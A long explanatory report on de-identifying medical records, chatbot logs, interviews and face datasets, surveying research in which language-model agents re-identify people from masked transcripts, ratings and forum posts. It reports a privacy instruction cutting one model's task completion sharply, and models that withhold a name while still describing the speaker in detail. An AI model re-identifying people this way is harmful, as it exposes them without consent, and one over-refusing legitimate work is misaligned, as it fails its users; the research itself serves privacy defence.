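A stricter rule called l-diversity requires each group to contain at least l different values in the sensitive column. It would block the release of the 1980s group in its current form. The rule can still fail if the values are too alike, such as four different cancers.

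HHS does not prescribe a value of k, because the right value depends on who will receive the data. The choice of which columns to treat as quasi-identifiers matters just as much, and it is difficult for long medical histories because almost any event can serve as one, like the births in medConfidential's example. If a curator generalised dates and diagnoses until every history matched several others, little would remain of the sequences that a model like Foresight learns from.

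### Differential privacy

To apply k-anonymity, a curator has to guess what an attacker knows. Differential privacy removes the need to guess. It adds random noise to a computation so that any one person's record can change the result only slightly. A randomised computation M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set of results S,

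Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, any result is at most 1.11 times as likely with one version of the record as with the other. The limit rises to about 2.7 times at ε = 1 and about 22,000 times at ε = 10, which is too high to guarantee much protection.

To apply differential privacy, the clinic could publish only the number of HIV patients in area 4053*, after adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. At ε = 0.5, the noise would raise or lower the count by 2 on average. An employer who already knew that three particular people had HIV would learn little about a fourth from the published figure. The same noise would barely matter in a count of 4,000, so differential privacy works best for large totals.

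Differential privacy's guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows, including facts that come out years later. Privacy losses also add up predictably, so two releases at ε = 0.5 have a combined ε of at most 1. Differential privacy does not stop people from drawing conclusions about groups. If a study links smoking to cancer, an insurer can apply the result to a smoker who was never in the study. It is also poorly suited to publishing individual records, because noise strong enough to hide a person's record also hides most of what it contains.

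### De-identifying clinical notes

Much of a medical record is free text, such as discharge summaries and nursing notes, where a name can appear anywhere. Safe Harbor applies to these names just as it does to names in a column. Curators detect the identifiers, then remove or replace them, and usually shift the dates.

MIMIC-III, the US intensive care dataset, shows an older version of this process. Its curators searched the notes for identifiers using dictionaries of names and places and regular expressions, which match patterns such as telephone numbers, and replaced what they found with bracketed placeholders. They also gave each patient a random offset and moved all of that patient's dates by it. Hospital stays therefore appear to take place between 2100 and 2200, but they keep their original length, weekday and approximate season. Patients over 89 appear to be more than 300 years old.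 Researchers must also sign a data use agreement to get the data.

Newer systems often detect identifying details with language models, which can use context to distinguish a doctor named May from the month. Curators also increasingly replace these details with surrogates, which are realistic but false, instead of the placeholders used in MIMIC-III. For *SHIELD*, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) prepared 1,381 notes from Stanford in this way. They gave patients and doctors invented names, encrypted record numbers while preserving their length and format, and shifted each patient's dates by 3 to 90 days. If the software misses a real name, readers will find it harder to spot among invented names than among placeholders.

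Date shifting moves all of a patient's dates by the same offset, so anyone who finds the patient's record and knows the true date of one event in it, perhaps from a news report of a car crash, can work out all the other dates.

### Why high recall is not enough

Developers of detection systems usually report recall, the share of identifiers that the system finds, and precision, the share of flagged items that are identifiers. Even a system with 99% recall can miss a name, and a single missed name can expose a patient. If a system catches each identifier independently with probability 0.99, it catches all 20 identifiers in a note with probability 0.99^20, or about 0.82, so about 18% of such notes keep at least one identifier. Reducing that share to 1% would require recall of about 99.95%.

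Real notes can contain many more identifiers. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) used 100 notes from the children's cancer service at a Texas hospital, with an average of 53 identifiers each. If a system removed 99% of identifiers, about 41% of notes with 53 identifiers would still contain at least one.

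The assumption that errors are independent is unrealistic, though. A system that misses an unusual surname once will probably miss it throughout the note. The errors are then concentrated in fewer notes, but the patients in those notes are easier to identify. The type of identifier matters too, since an appointment date left in a note reveals much less than a surname.

Recall figures also depend on the gold standard, the human labels that researchers treat as correct. Palacios and colleagues had three trained annotators mark 5,322 identifiers in their notes, then tested eight large language models and two purpose-built systems. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 96.0% of the marked identifiers. Of the purpose-built systems, OpenMed PII found 80.1% and Stanford's TiDE found 75.9%. TiDE normally receives a list of each patient's real details, but the researchers withheld it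 so that all the systems had the same input. They also tried TiDE with the list on a second set of notes, and its recall hardly changed.

The models also flagged 414 items that the annotators had not marked. An expert reviewed 49 of these, which would normally count as false alarms, and confirmed that all 49 were identifiers. Most of the overlooked items were local: the hospital's abbreviation "TCH", building names and operating-room codes. The team then relabelled the ten notes with the largest discrepancies, which added 227 identifiers. Sonnet's recall on those notes fell from 97.2% to 84.7%, then rose to 98.0% when the researchers named the missing categories in its instructions.

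These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the team chose the ten notes for their discrepancies and wrote the new instructions after studying errors in the same collection. A hospital's abbreviation also reveals little if the curator has already announced where the notes came from. Details like these become dangerous when combined with a rare diagnosis and a date. Palacios and colleagues cite a test on hospital discharge data from Washington State. The data contained no names or addresses but included the hospital, the diagnosis and the attending physician. The privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney used news reports to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records.

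Even after every listed identifier has been found and removed, language models can sometimes work out who a text is about from the remaining details.

### Moving a system to another hospital

A hospital that adopts an existing system usually has to rely on scores measured on records from elsewhere. Posada and colleagues trained a small model on Stanford notes so that hospitals could run it on their own computers. It found 79% of hospital names in the Stanford test notes but only 39% in i2b2, a widely used benchmark from 2014. A model trained on radiology reports found 87% of the hospital names in i2b2, so they were not especially hard to detect. Some of the gap may come from differences in how the two datasets define their labels. The researchers attribute near-zero scores on ages to these differences.

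Patients' names can cause a similar drop within a single dataset. Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, filled MIMIC-III's placeholders with invented identifiers and trained several models on 1,000 notes with typical US names and addresses. One of them, the small language model BERT, had 99% recall on similar notes. Its recall was 80% with Mandarin identifiers, 77% with Spanish ones and 75% with Bengali ones. Recall for men's and women's names was usually similar.

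A hospital that checked only its average recall could therefore leave patients from minority communities with much less protection than everyone else. This seems easy to fix. When the researchers trained BERT on identifiers from several languages and English-speaking countries, its recall rose above 99% for all of them, and it did nearly as well on a variety they had left out of training. The invented identifiers came from a software library with limited lists for some languages, so real patients' names may be harder to detect.

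The much larger Llama-70B reached at least 95% on every language without such training, but it masked a lot of ordinary text and processed about 10 words a second, compared with about 2,000 for BERT. That difference in speed could decide which model a hospital with millions of notes uses.

### Rewriting notes with differential privacy

Detection systems offer no guarantee about what they miss, so some researchers have tried applying differential privacy to the text itself. In *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes*, Miranda, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested two methods on 102 notes from intensive care patients. Both methods replace words at random, preferring words of similar meaning. The researchers counted how many identifiers survived these methods, ordinary detection, and combinations of detection and word replacement.

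Language models alone did badly. GPT-4o, which had the lowest leakage of the five models tested, missed 310 of 879 identifiers and wrongly flagged 4,848 other items. Random rewriting alone was also inadequate. At weak settings, one method left about three quarters of the identifiers in place. Leakage stayed below 10% only when a language model redacted the notes before the rewriting.

Rewriting the notes made them much less useful for training a classifier to label drugs and disorders. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a classifier trained on the original notes scored 0.91, and one trained on notes that a language model had only redacted scored 0.97. The best score after both redaction and rewriting was about 0.45. The scores are rough because there were only 102 notes, but the gap is very large.

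The formal guarantee was also weak. Miranda and colleagues used values of ε from 8 to 1,024 and acknowledge that the theoretical protection fades above 10. For one of the two methods, metric differential privacy, the guarantee covers only swapping one word for a similar one, which is much weaker than hiding whether a patient's record is in the dataset. They recommend redaction followed by rewriting, but by their own figures this makes sense only for a curator who can tolerate a large loss of usefulness. For most purposes, a better detector and controlled access seem preferable.

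### Text beside and inside medical images

Hospitals often release scans together with the reports that describe them, so a curator has to de-identify both. Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, tested 13 detectors together on 400 German cardiology letters and replaced anything that at least one flagged. Only one of 2,800 mentions of a person's name remained, but 9.5% of letters and 13.3% of patients still had at least one identifier that the researchers had meant to replace.

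Those results may be optimistic. The researchers started from letters that were already de-identified and inserted invented identifiers, which may be easier to find than real ones. They also left dates unchanged and did not count them. In reaching the near-perfect result for names, the detectors also altered about 13% of the ordinary words.

Maier and colleagues also tried to link mentions of the same patient across letters using the surrounding words. After the names were replaced, the attack did no better than guessing. But it succeeded only 2.7% of the time with the original names in place, so it was a weak test of how well replacement protects patients.

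Medical image files usually carry patient details in a header, but the picture itself may also contain them. Ultrasound machines, for example, may write the patient's name into a corner of the image. Clearing the header doesn't remove that name, so software has to find the lettering in the image and cover it. Even an image with no lettering may not be anonymous. Someone can reconstruct a face from a head scan, and Maier and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers re-identified patients from de-identified chest X-rays.

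### Models trained on de-identified records

A model trained on medical records can leak their contents. A generative model learns to predict the next word or event, and training makes it more likely to produce the sequences in its data. If a sequence is unusual or appears many times, the model may memorise it almost exactly, and someone who enters the beginning of a note may then get the rest. De-identification reduces the harm, since the output should contain a placeholder or an invented name. However, a relative or colleague could still recognise the patient from the medical history.

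Researchers have obtained near-copies of training pictures from image generators, but the evidence that models reproduce clinical text is weaker. In 2021 Eric Lehman and colleagues put invented patient names into MIMIC-III notes, trained BERT models on them and tried to recover the names and associated conditions. Simple methods largely failed, though the team warned that more sophisticated attacks might succeed. BERT fills in missing words and does not normally write long passages, so this result is weak evidence about today's generative models.

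There is better evidence that a model can reveal whether a particular note was in its training data. In *De-identification is not always enough*, Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to assign diagnosis and procedure codes, using 8,066 de-identified MIMIC-III discharge summaries. They attacked it with membership inference, which exploits models' tendency to behave differently on examples they have seen. The attack reached an AUC of 0.79, meaning that it ranked a training note above a new note 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

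The attacker must already have the patient's note, so the attack reveals only that the developer trained on it. This is usually harmless for a general intensive care dataset, but if the model was trained on the patients of an addiction clinic, it would reveal that the person had been treated there. The study is evidence that models retain traces of individual records. It does not show that models reproduce those records, because the classifier outputs only codes.

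Removing names more thoroughly would not have stopped the membership inference attack. Sarkar and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Vakili and Dalianis, in which such attacks worked about equally well on models trained with real names and with pseudonyms. Sarkar and colleagues also tried training on synthetic notes, which GPT-3.5 wrote from key phrases in the real ones. When the synthetic notes were nearly as useful as the real notes, they carried similar privacy risks.

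Differential privacy directly limits membership inference. A developer can limit how much each record affects the model during training and add noise at every step. An attack's advantage is the rate at which it correctly recognises training notes minus the rate at which it wrongly flags new ones. Under ε-differential privacy, this advantage is at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

Sarkar and colleagues' attack had an advantage of 0.47 against a classifier trained without differential privacy. Even at ε = 1, differential privacy only guarantees an advantage of at most about 0.46, barely below what the attack achieved. To guarantee an advantage below 0.1, a developer would need an ε of about 0.2, which would probably reduce accuracy a lot. Real attacks often do much worse than the bound allows, so a larger ε can still give useful protection, but the developer then has to rely more on testing than on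 proof.

Foresight could be riskier than a classifier because it generates medical histories. Someone who knew several events in a patient's life could enter them and see whether the model continued with that patient's real history or a typical one. The researchers kept the national model inside NHS England's secure environment, where few people could try this. A developer who publishes a similar model for download cannot limit who tries this or take the model back if someone succeeds.

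## De-identifying posts, chats and interviews

Posts, chats and interviews are often easier to trace to a person than a medical history is, because people repeat the same details on a staff page, a LinkedIn profile or another forum. If a curator deletes a marine biologist's name from an interview but leaves in her account of her thesis, a reader may be able to find the thesis with her name on it. A medical history can also identify a patient, but little of it usually appears elsewhere under their name.

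### How social data reach a dataset

Some curators scrape social data by running a program that downloads web pages and copies the text. Others use a platform's API, an interface that lets software request posts directly from the company's servers. AI companies pay some platforms for this access. Curators can also log what people type into a chatbot, or recruit people and interview them, as Anthropic (2025) did with 1,250 professionals.

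| Route | Example | What people learned beforehand | What the curator removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping | Forum posts in a general web crawl | Usually nothing from the curator | Often nothing |
| Platform interface | Pushshift, an archive of Reddit posts | Reddit's terms said that others could access public posts | Little; usernames stayed |
| Paid deal | Reddit's 2024 agreements with Google and OpenAI | Reddit's terms let it license posts to other companies | Unknown; the agreements are not public |
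| Donated chats | WildChat, a million chats with a free chatbot built on OpenAI's models | Users agreed to the collection and release of their chats in return for free access | Names and similar details that software detected; IP addresses, which the curators replaced with codes |
| Logged chats | LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million chats, mostly from a site for comparing chatbots | The site's terms said that it could collect and release chats | Names and similar details that software detected |
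| Recruited interviews | Anthropic Interviewer | Participants agreed to research use and public release | Some identifying details |

People whose posts are collected through scraping, an API or a paid deal rarely get to decide whether they are included in a dataset. US research rules usually exempt publicly available information, and a paid deal gives the buyer the platform's permission but not the author's consent. Removing usernames does little to protect people if their posts are kept word for word, because anyone can search the web for a sentence to look for the original.

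Chatbot users get more notice, though few people read terms of service. What they type is often more private than a post. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, cite both chat datasets as examples of releases that relied on name masking. As with clinical notes, software covers names and similar details and leaves the rest of the text unchanged.

### AOL and Netflix

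In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million web searches by some 650,000 people, with a number in place of each name. Each person's searches all carried the same number, and people had searched for their own towns, relatives and illnesses. Reporters at the *New York Times* used one set of searches to find a 62-year-old widow in Georgia. AOL withdrew the file within days, but others had already copied it.

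The same year, Netflix released about 100 million film ratings by 480,000 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that someone who knew a few of a subscriber's ratings and their approximate dates could usually find that subscriber's full record. They also matched some records to public reviews on the film site IMDb.

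In this kind of attack, called linkage, the attacker has some facts about a known person and looks for the anonymous record that best fits those facts. Rare facts count for more, since thousands of people rated the year's biggest film but few rated an obscure documentary. The attacker accepts the best match only if it fits clearly better than the second-best. As with long medical histories, making the records k-anonymous would have left little useful data.

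In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated the Netflix attack with AI agents, which are language models that can run code or search the web over many steps. The researchers drew 1,000 subscribers from the data and gave each agent two to eight of one subscriber's ratings, with some stars and dates altered. With eight ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 99% of the time and the older method at least 98% of the time. With only two, GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time, the better version of the older method 60.2%, and Claude 4.5 53.3%.

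The agents therefore added little accuracy when they had plenty of ratings. But they needed only plain instructions, whereas a specialist had to design and tune the older method. The test was easier than a real attack because the pool was small and always contained the right person.

Ko and colleagues also gave a web-searching agent 40 AOL search histories, after removing histories in which people had searched for their own names. The agent identified ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public sources. The researchers had chosen histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests, so the result is weak evidence of how many AOL users an agent could identify.

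### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

Anthropic Interviewer uses Anthropic's Claude model to conduct interviews. In December 2025 Anthropic published its interviews with 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 people in creative jobs and 125 scientists. Anthropic had recruited the participants through crowdworking platforms, and each spent 10 to 15 minutes describing how they use AI at work.

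Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, wrote to Anthropic a day later to say that some of the scientists were identifiable. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) describes using a language model to find the 24 transcripts from scientists that mentioned a specific publication. She then had an agent search the web for each publication and rate its confidence in the match. Seven matches received the top rating, and she accepted six after checking them by hand. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

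The six transcripts are a quarter of those Li searched for, but they cover about 5% of the 125 scientists. Matching a transcript to a paper with several authors narrows down who the speaker could be but does not identify them. Some of the publications, though, were theses with a single author.

The low cost may also matter legally, because the GDPR's test of identifiability depends partly on cost. A transcript that was anonymous when identification took an expert several days may no longer be anonymous.

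In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues tried a different agent on transcripts from 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The agent named 11 people and refused or gave no name for the other 22. The researchers judged nine of the names correct and rejected two because the transcript contradicted the person's academic profile. Neither they nor Li could fully verify their matches, nine and six respectively, because only Anthropic and the participants know who took part. Ko and colleagues also matched six scientists but could not tell whether they were the same six as Li's.

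#### What the participants agreed to

Anthropic replied to Li that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and had been free to leave out identifying details. It described its redactions as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". A company spokesperson added in Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026) that participants knew their responses would be public and that none were attributed to an individual.

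But the interviewer had told people in the general workforce group that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Literally, this means only that Anthropic will not name them, but many people would take it to mean that nobody could find out who they were.

Anthropic has a good case that the participants authorised the release, but a weaker one that they understood the risk. It advised them to withhold identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. Its interviewer then asked the scientists to walk it through a recent project, and Li found that in several cases its follow-up questions drew out the details that made the project identifiable. She told Northeastern University that people share information gradually and may not realise how much they have shared.

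Identifying the scientists could also have caused more than embarrassment. Some admitted that they lacked confidence in their technical skills, and some described uses of AI that their institutions might not allow. Others implicitly criticized their colleagues, who had not given consent.

Li asked Anthropic to take the dataset down, at least temporarily, and to seek consent again. Anthropic changed the dataset's description to make clear that consent covered the raw transcripts, and had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.

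Anthropic's later interviews came with different terms. Before a study of 81,000 users, Anthropic told them it might publish their responses with personally identifying information removed. It de-identified the responses before its researchers analysed them, and staff checked each published quotation by hand. For sessions after 23 March 2026, Anthropic says it may publish de-identified responses in line with the choices people make during the session. A separate policy allows it to share interview data with selected outside researchers or journalists. Under terms like these, de-identification is part of what people agree to, so the company is obliged to do it properly.

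#### Ordinary chats

There is much less evidence about ordinary conversations with chatbots, which can reveal more about a person over time because the chatbot asks questions. A search for "knee pain" reveals little, but someone who asks a chatbot about their knee may go on to explain when, where and during which sport they hurt it.

Ko and colleagues selected 30 privacy-relevant ChatGPT conversations, masked names, email addresses and file paths, and gave them all to an agent with web search. The agent correctly named one person. The researchers could check the answer because the conversations came from a group of at most 12 people connected to them. One success shows the attack is possible, but doesn't give a useful estimate of how many people in WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M are at risk.

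### Matching accounts across websites

Many people write under a pseudonym online, and a dataset of their posts can expose them if someone links the account to their real name. Lermen and colleagues tested this on Hacker News, a technology forum. They chose 338 users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so that they could check the results without exposing anyone who was hiding their identity. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, usernames and links. An agent then searched the web for each person, which cost $1 to $4 per person.

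The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 users, a recall of 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times, so its precision, the share of its answers that were right, was 90%. In two smaller tests on Reddit users, recall was between 25% and 52% and precision between 72% and 90%.

These users were easier to find than most because they had not tried to hide who they were, and the summaries could still include their employers and the names of people they knew. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this bias but conclude that pseudonyms offer no meaningful protection online. Their tests don't support that conclusion for people who take care to keep two identities apart.

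The researchers also tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. Language models summarised the accounts, a similarity search produced a shortlist for each profile, and a stronger model compared the most likely candidates. At 99% precision, the models found 45.1% of the people. An adapted version of the Netflix method found 0.1%. It could use only fixed categories such as city, employer and programming language, while the models could use anything in the text.

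Film discussions were much harder to match. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who posted in both the main film forum and smaller ones, and treated each person's posts in the two places as separate accounts. At 90% precision, the models matched only 3.1% of users who had mentioned a single film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. People who repeat more details therefore seem much easier to match.

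In another test, the researchers split Reddit users' histories into two parts a year apart. The models could match about a third of these users at 99% precision. This resembles linking someone's abandoned account to their new one, although a person trying to start afresh might change their habits more than these users did.

### AgentDoxx

Nobody outside Anthropic can say how many of its interviewees an agent failed to identify, because there is no public list of who they are. *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) addresses this problem with 822 synthetic interviews based on real people whose identities are known to the researchers. These people had answered questions about themselves on the Reddit forum r/IAmA and linked to web pages about their work.

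A language model collected facts from those pages and wrote an interview around them, using eight questions modelled on Anthropic's. The researchers removed all personal names and other direct identifiers, such as the title of a book the speaker had written. In a test, 30 evaluators could not tell the synthetic interviews from real ones and were right 49.3% of the time.

Wen and Li tested 15 combinations of model, reasoning setting and web search access. They told each model to identify the speaker and blocked search results from r/IAmA. The best five combinations each identified 47.0% to 48.3% of the speakers. Two of the five used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which anyone can download and run without a company's safeguards.

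When the models failed to identify a speaker, it was usually because search had not returned the right person. Once the right person appeared in a search result, the models identified them 91.2% of the time, but even the best configuration retrieved the right person for only 53.3% of interviews. With search turned off, three open-weight models still identified 15% to 28% of the speakers from what they had learned in training.

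The scoring may slightly overstate how well the models did. A model could give several names and was scored as correct if any of them was right. The name-matching software also allowed for spelling differences, with a threshold loose enough to accept "John Stone" for "John Smith".

#### How far the results apply to ordinary people

The same researchers also ran an agent on all 1,250 real Anthropic interviews, and the rate was far lower. The agent gave a confident answer for 124 transcripts, but in 60 of these it had only found Anthropic's dataset online. The researchers ran the promising searches up to four times and generally accepted a match only if the same person came up in at least three runs. This left 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews.

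Much of the gap probably comes from who the people were. More than half of the people behind the AgentDoxx interviews were journalists, filmmakers, company heads, professors or actors. Their interviews also contained facts taken from web pages, so a matching page was likely to exist. A dispatcher or an office assistant may have no such page and may talk about things nobody has put online.

A stronger model might have identified more than 3.4% of people, since the agent used GPT-5.4-mini, a small model that was not among the 15 configurations. Some of the 43 identifications could also be wrong, because an agent can make the same mistake three times. Li, Wen and Li applied different checks to the same 1,250 transcripts and counted 53 identifiable ones. A curator could reasonably expect an agent to identify a few per cent of people in a dataset like this, and a higher share of scientists, because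 they publish descriptions of their work.

### Confidence and precision

An attacker who does not know the right answers needs a way to tell good guesses from bad ones. If a model names 1,000 people and only 300 names are right, the list is of limited use. The list is much more dangerous if the model can also pick out most of the 300 correct names.

Wen and Li asked several models to label each name they gave with a level of confidence. For the six strongest configurations with search, 18% to 45% of all the names were right, compared with 89% to 97% of those labelled high or very high confidence. An attacker could therefore discard the other names without checking anything by hand.

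Some models' labels were less reliable. Names that Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled "very high" were correct 97% of the time, but those it labelled "high" were correct only 44% of the time. When DeepSeek-V4 Flash labelled a name "very high", it was right 99% of the time with search but only 55% without it. An attacker would have to test a model on known cases before relying on its labels.

Precision also depends on how many people an attacker could possibly find. Let π be the share of accounts that have a match in the collection being searched. Let T be the share of those that the attack matches correctly and F the share that it matches wrongly. Let W be the share of accounts without a match for which the attack names someone anyway. Lermen and colleagues show that

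precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)W).

Suppose an attack correctly identifies 45% of the accounts that have a match, never misidentifies the rest of them, and gives a false match for 1% of the accounts that have none. If half of 10,000 accounts have a match, the attack makes 2,250 correct matches and 50 false ones, so its precision is about 98%. If only 100 accounts have a match, it makes 45 correct matches and 99 false ones, and its precision falls to 31%.

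Wen and Li's results fit this pattern. Confident answers were right 90% of the time for professors but only 48% for actors, who share their credits with the rest of the cast, so the credits are less specific to any one person. The people models can rarely find may therefore be the most likely to have someone else's words attributed to them, or their own attributed to a stranger.

Lermen and colleagues estimate that their attack could still find 9% of matchable Reddit users at 90% precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match. This is doubtful because, by their formula, the attack would have to wrongly name no more than about one in a million of the people without a match. The researchers tested only 5,000 such people, too few to measure so low a rate. They caution that their figures vary a lot when matches are rare.

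### Defences and what they cost

Wen and Li tried several defences on 143 of their interviews, chosen from those whose speakers at least one model had already identified. The identification rate before any defence was therefore high, averaging 75.1% across 12 configurations. Name masking changed only 0.42% of the characters and reduced the average to 62.0%, but Kimi K3 still identified 85.3% of the speakers. The masking software had looked for names and places, but a role, a project and a period of time can identify a person without either. Paraphrasing the masked text reduced the average further, to 45.9%.

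#### False details

Replacing true details with plausible false ones, such as a different city or former job, worked better, reducing the average to 34.2%. No model could identify the speaker in 44 of the 143 interviews. In other cases, the models noticed that some details did not fit and dismissed them as transcription errors. The researchers also worked from a list of each person's real attributes, which a curator may not have.

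False details can make a dataset misleading. A researcher studying how nurses use AI would draw wrong conclusions from a transcript that turns a nurse into a teacher. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Look Twice before You Leap*, tested false details on 525 synthetic Reddit conversations. They counted how often a model could guess attributes such as age, location and occupation, which is much easier than finding a name. Inserting false attributes reduced correct guesses from 44% to 12%, but about two-thirds of the rewritten texts contained unsupported new information.

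#### Privacy instructions

A company that offers a model can instruct it not to identify people. In Wen and Li's test, this reduced the average identification rate to 21.6%, the lowest of any defence. GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified nobody. The instruction had little effect on others, and the rate for GPT-5 Mini at its lowest reasoning setting fell only from 61.5% to 58.0%.

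Withholding a speaker's name does not always protect them. In 58% of the cases where a model withheld the name, the answer still described the speaker in detail. One such answer gave the speaker's field, two institutions and an unusual type of lectureship, which would be enough to search for them. In 37% of these cases, the model had already retrieved the speaker's name.

Privacy instructions can also keep models from completing legitimate tasks. Ko and colleagues gave models pairs of small tables that had exactly one person in common. When they asked only for an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more, Claude 4.5 still linked the shared person in 77% of cases. A privacy instruction reduced this to 7%, while task completion fell only from 97% to 92%. When a user asked for a particular person's record, the instruction reduced Claude's success at linking the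 person from 98% to 3%, but task completion also fell from 99% to 45%. GPT-5's task completion fell by only five percentage points on the same tasks.

A curator cannot rely on this defence in any case, because someone who downloads the dataset can also run an open-weight model without the instruction.

#### Adversarial rewriting

In adversarial rewriting, one model tries to infer facts about the speaker and another rewrites the text to prevent this. They repeat the process until the first model can infer nothing more or reaches a set limit. Li, Wen and Li compared an existing version of this method with their own system, AURA, on the 53 real interviews they had found to be identifiable. AURA first uses a web-searching model to find details in a transcript that could identify the speaker, including ones that no standard list would contain. It then replaces only the risky passages, choosing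 among several rewrites.

The researchers measured usefulness by counting how many links between a speaker's background and their views or experiences a reader could still recover. The table shows the range across three attacking models.

| Method | Interviews still identified, out of 53 | Links kept |
|---|---|---|
| Name masking | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, short instruction | 11–18 | 87.0% |
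| One rewrite, detailed instruction | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| Existing adversarial rewriting | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with risks found by web search | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Differentially private word replacement, ε = 10 | 0 | 0.0% |
| Differentially private word replacement, ε = 140 | 4–10 | 59.3% |

The detailed instruction protected people less well than the short one, perhaps because it also told the model what to preserve. At ε = 10, differential privacy protected everyone by destroying the content. AURA offers the best compromise here, but a study that depends on how people's backgrounds relate to their views would lose about a quarter of its material. Most of AURA's privacy advantage came from searching for risks first. When it used the older method's fixed list of attributes, it protected people about as well as that method did.

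Adversarial rewriting can also expose the data it is meant to protect, because a curator who uses a commercial model has to send it the original text. Duan and colleagues tested small models that run on the curator's own computer instead. These models often flagged nonexistent risks and removed harmless text, so the researchers added a step in which the model checks each flagged risk before any text is changed. On the synthetic Reddit conversations, this step raised usefulness from 0.73 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but correct guesses about the writer also rose slightly, from 19% to 21%.

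Of these methods, only differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee, and a curator cannot improve the protection of a copy that someone has already downloaded. On Wen and Li's 143 interviews, before any defence was applied, GPT-4.1 Mini with search identified 42.0% of speakers and GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest setting identified 95.1%. The two models were released 15 months apart and differ in more than age, but next year's models may still identify speakers whom this year's cannot.

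#### Keeping the text private

A company can avoid much of this risk by letting outsiders study chats without seeing them. In a pilot programme, Anthropic let three research institutions design studies of Claude conversations and run those studies through Anthropic Insights, a tool that groups conversations and describes the patterns. Anthropic staff reviewed the description of every group of conversations for privacy and safety before sharing any results.

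This is much safer than publishing masked transcripts. It suits questions about how common a use is better than research that depends on people's exact words. It also lets the company control what outsiders can learn about its product, whereas anyone can examine WildChat without asking permission.

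## How face images are gathered through web search

Curators of face datasets often type a name into an image search engine and download the faces it returns, without contacting the people in the pictures.

### From photo shoots to news photographs

The first large face dataset, FERET, came from photo shoots. According to Raji and Fried, the US Department of Defense and NIST funded it with $6.5 million. The FERET team held 15 photo sessions with the same set-up between August 1993 and July 1996. The dataset eventually contained 14,126 pictures of 1,199 people. If all the money went on photography, each picture cost about $460.

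Recognition systems trained on controlled photographs could fail in everyday conditions, such as when the light changed or someone put on a scarf or glasses. Researchers therefore wanted more varied pictures.

The curators of Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), most of them at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, got that variety from news photographs. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) describes how LFW was made, as an example of the documentation it recommends for every dataset. The curators began with photographs and captions that an earlier project had collected from news sites. After software detected the faces, the curators discarded false detections and duplicates, took each person's name from the caption and cropped the pictures to a standard size.

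Labeled Faces in the Wild, released in 2007, contains 13,233 pictures of 5,749 people. Nobody explicitly told these people about the dataset. Gebru and colleagues record that the people pictured did not consent either, and give as the reason that the pictures and captions were already public.

LFW was more useful for testing than for training, because 4,069 of its people appear in only one photograph. A system needs several pictures of each person to learn to match different photographs of them. Captioned news photos rarely include that many of one person, but a search engine can return hundreds of pictures of a popular actor. Later curators therefore tended to start with a list of celebrities.

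Datasets grew quickly once curators turned to the web, as the figures from Raji and Fried's survey show.

| Years | Datasets counted | Average number of images |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1996 | 5 | 2,032 |
| 1996–2006 | 37 | 11,250 |
| 2007–2013 | 33 | 46,308 |
| 2014 onwards | 45 | 2,620,489 |

The last average is much higher because it includes one dataset, Celeb 500K, which has 50 million images. Without Celeb 500K, the average would be about 1.5 million, still more than 30 times the figure for the previous period.

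Consent became rare at the same time. According to Biometric Update's *Datasets behind face biometrics reveal fields' ethical backslide*, the survey found that the share of datasets collected with subjects' consent fell from over 86% in 1996–2006 to 8.7% in the latest period. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (Dulhanty and Wong, 2020) lists seven prominent open datasets for training face recognition, released between 2014 and 2018. The curators did not obtain informed consent for any of them.

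### VGG Face, step by step

VGG Face, released by University of Oxford researchers in 2015, is a good example of the search method. In *Deep Face Recognition* (2015), Parkhi, Vedaldi and Zisserman explain that they combined automation with human checking and had to balance the purity of the data against the time it took. *VGG Face* (2021), by the artist and researcher Adam Harvey, describes many of the steps. It is part of Exposing.ai, his project on where face datasets come from and who uses them.

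1. The team made a list of 5,000 candidates by taking the most popular men and women from the celebrity list on the film site IMDb. It also collected information from IMDb about their ethnicity, age and family relationships.
2. It entered each name into Google Image Search.
3. It downloaded 200 images for each name, a million in all.
4. Human annotators looked through these and decided which people had enough usable pictures.
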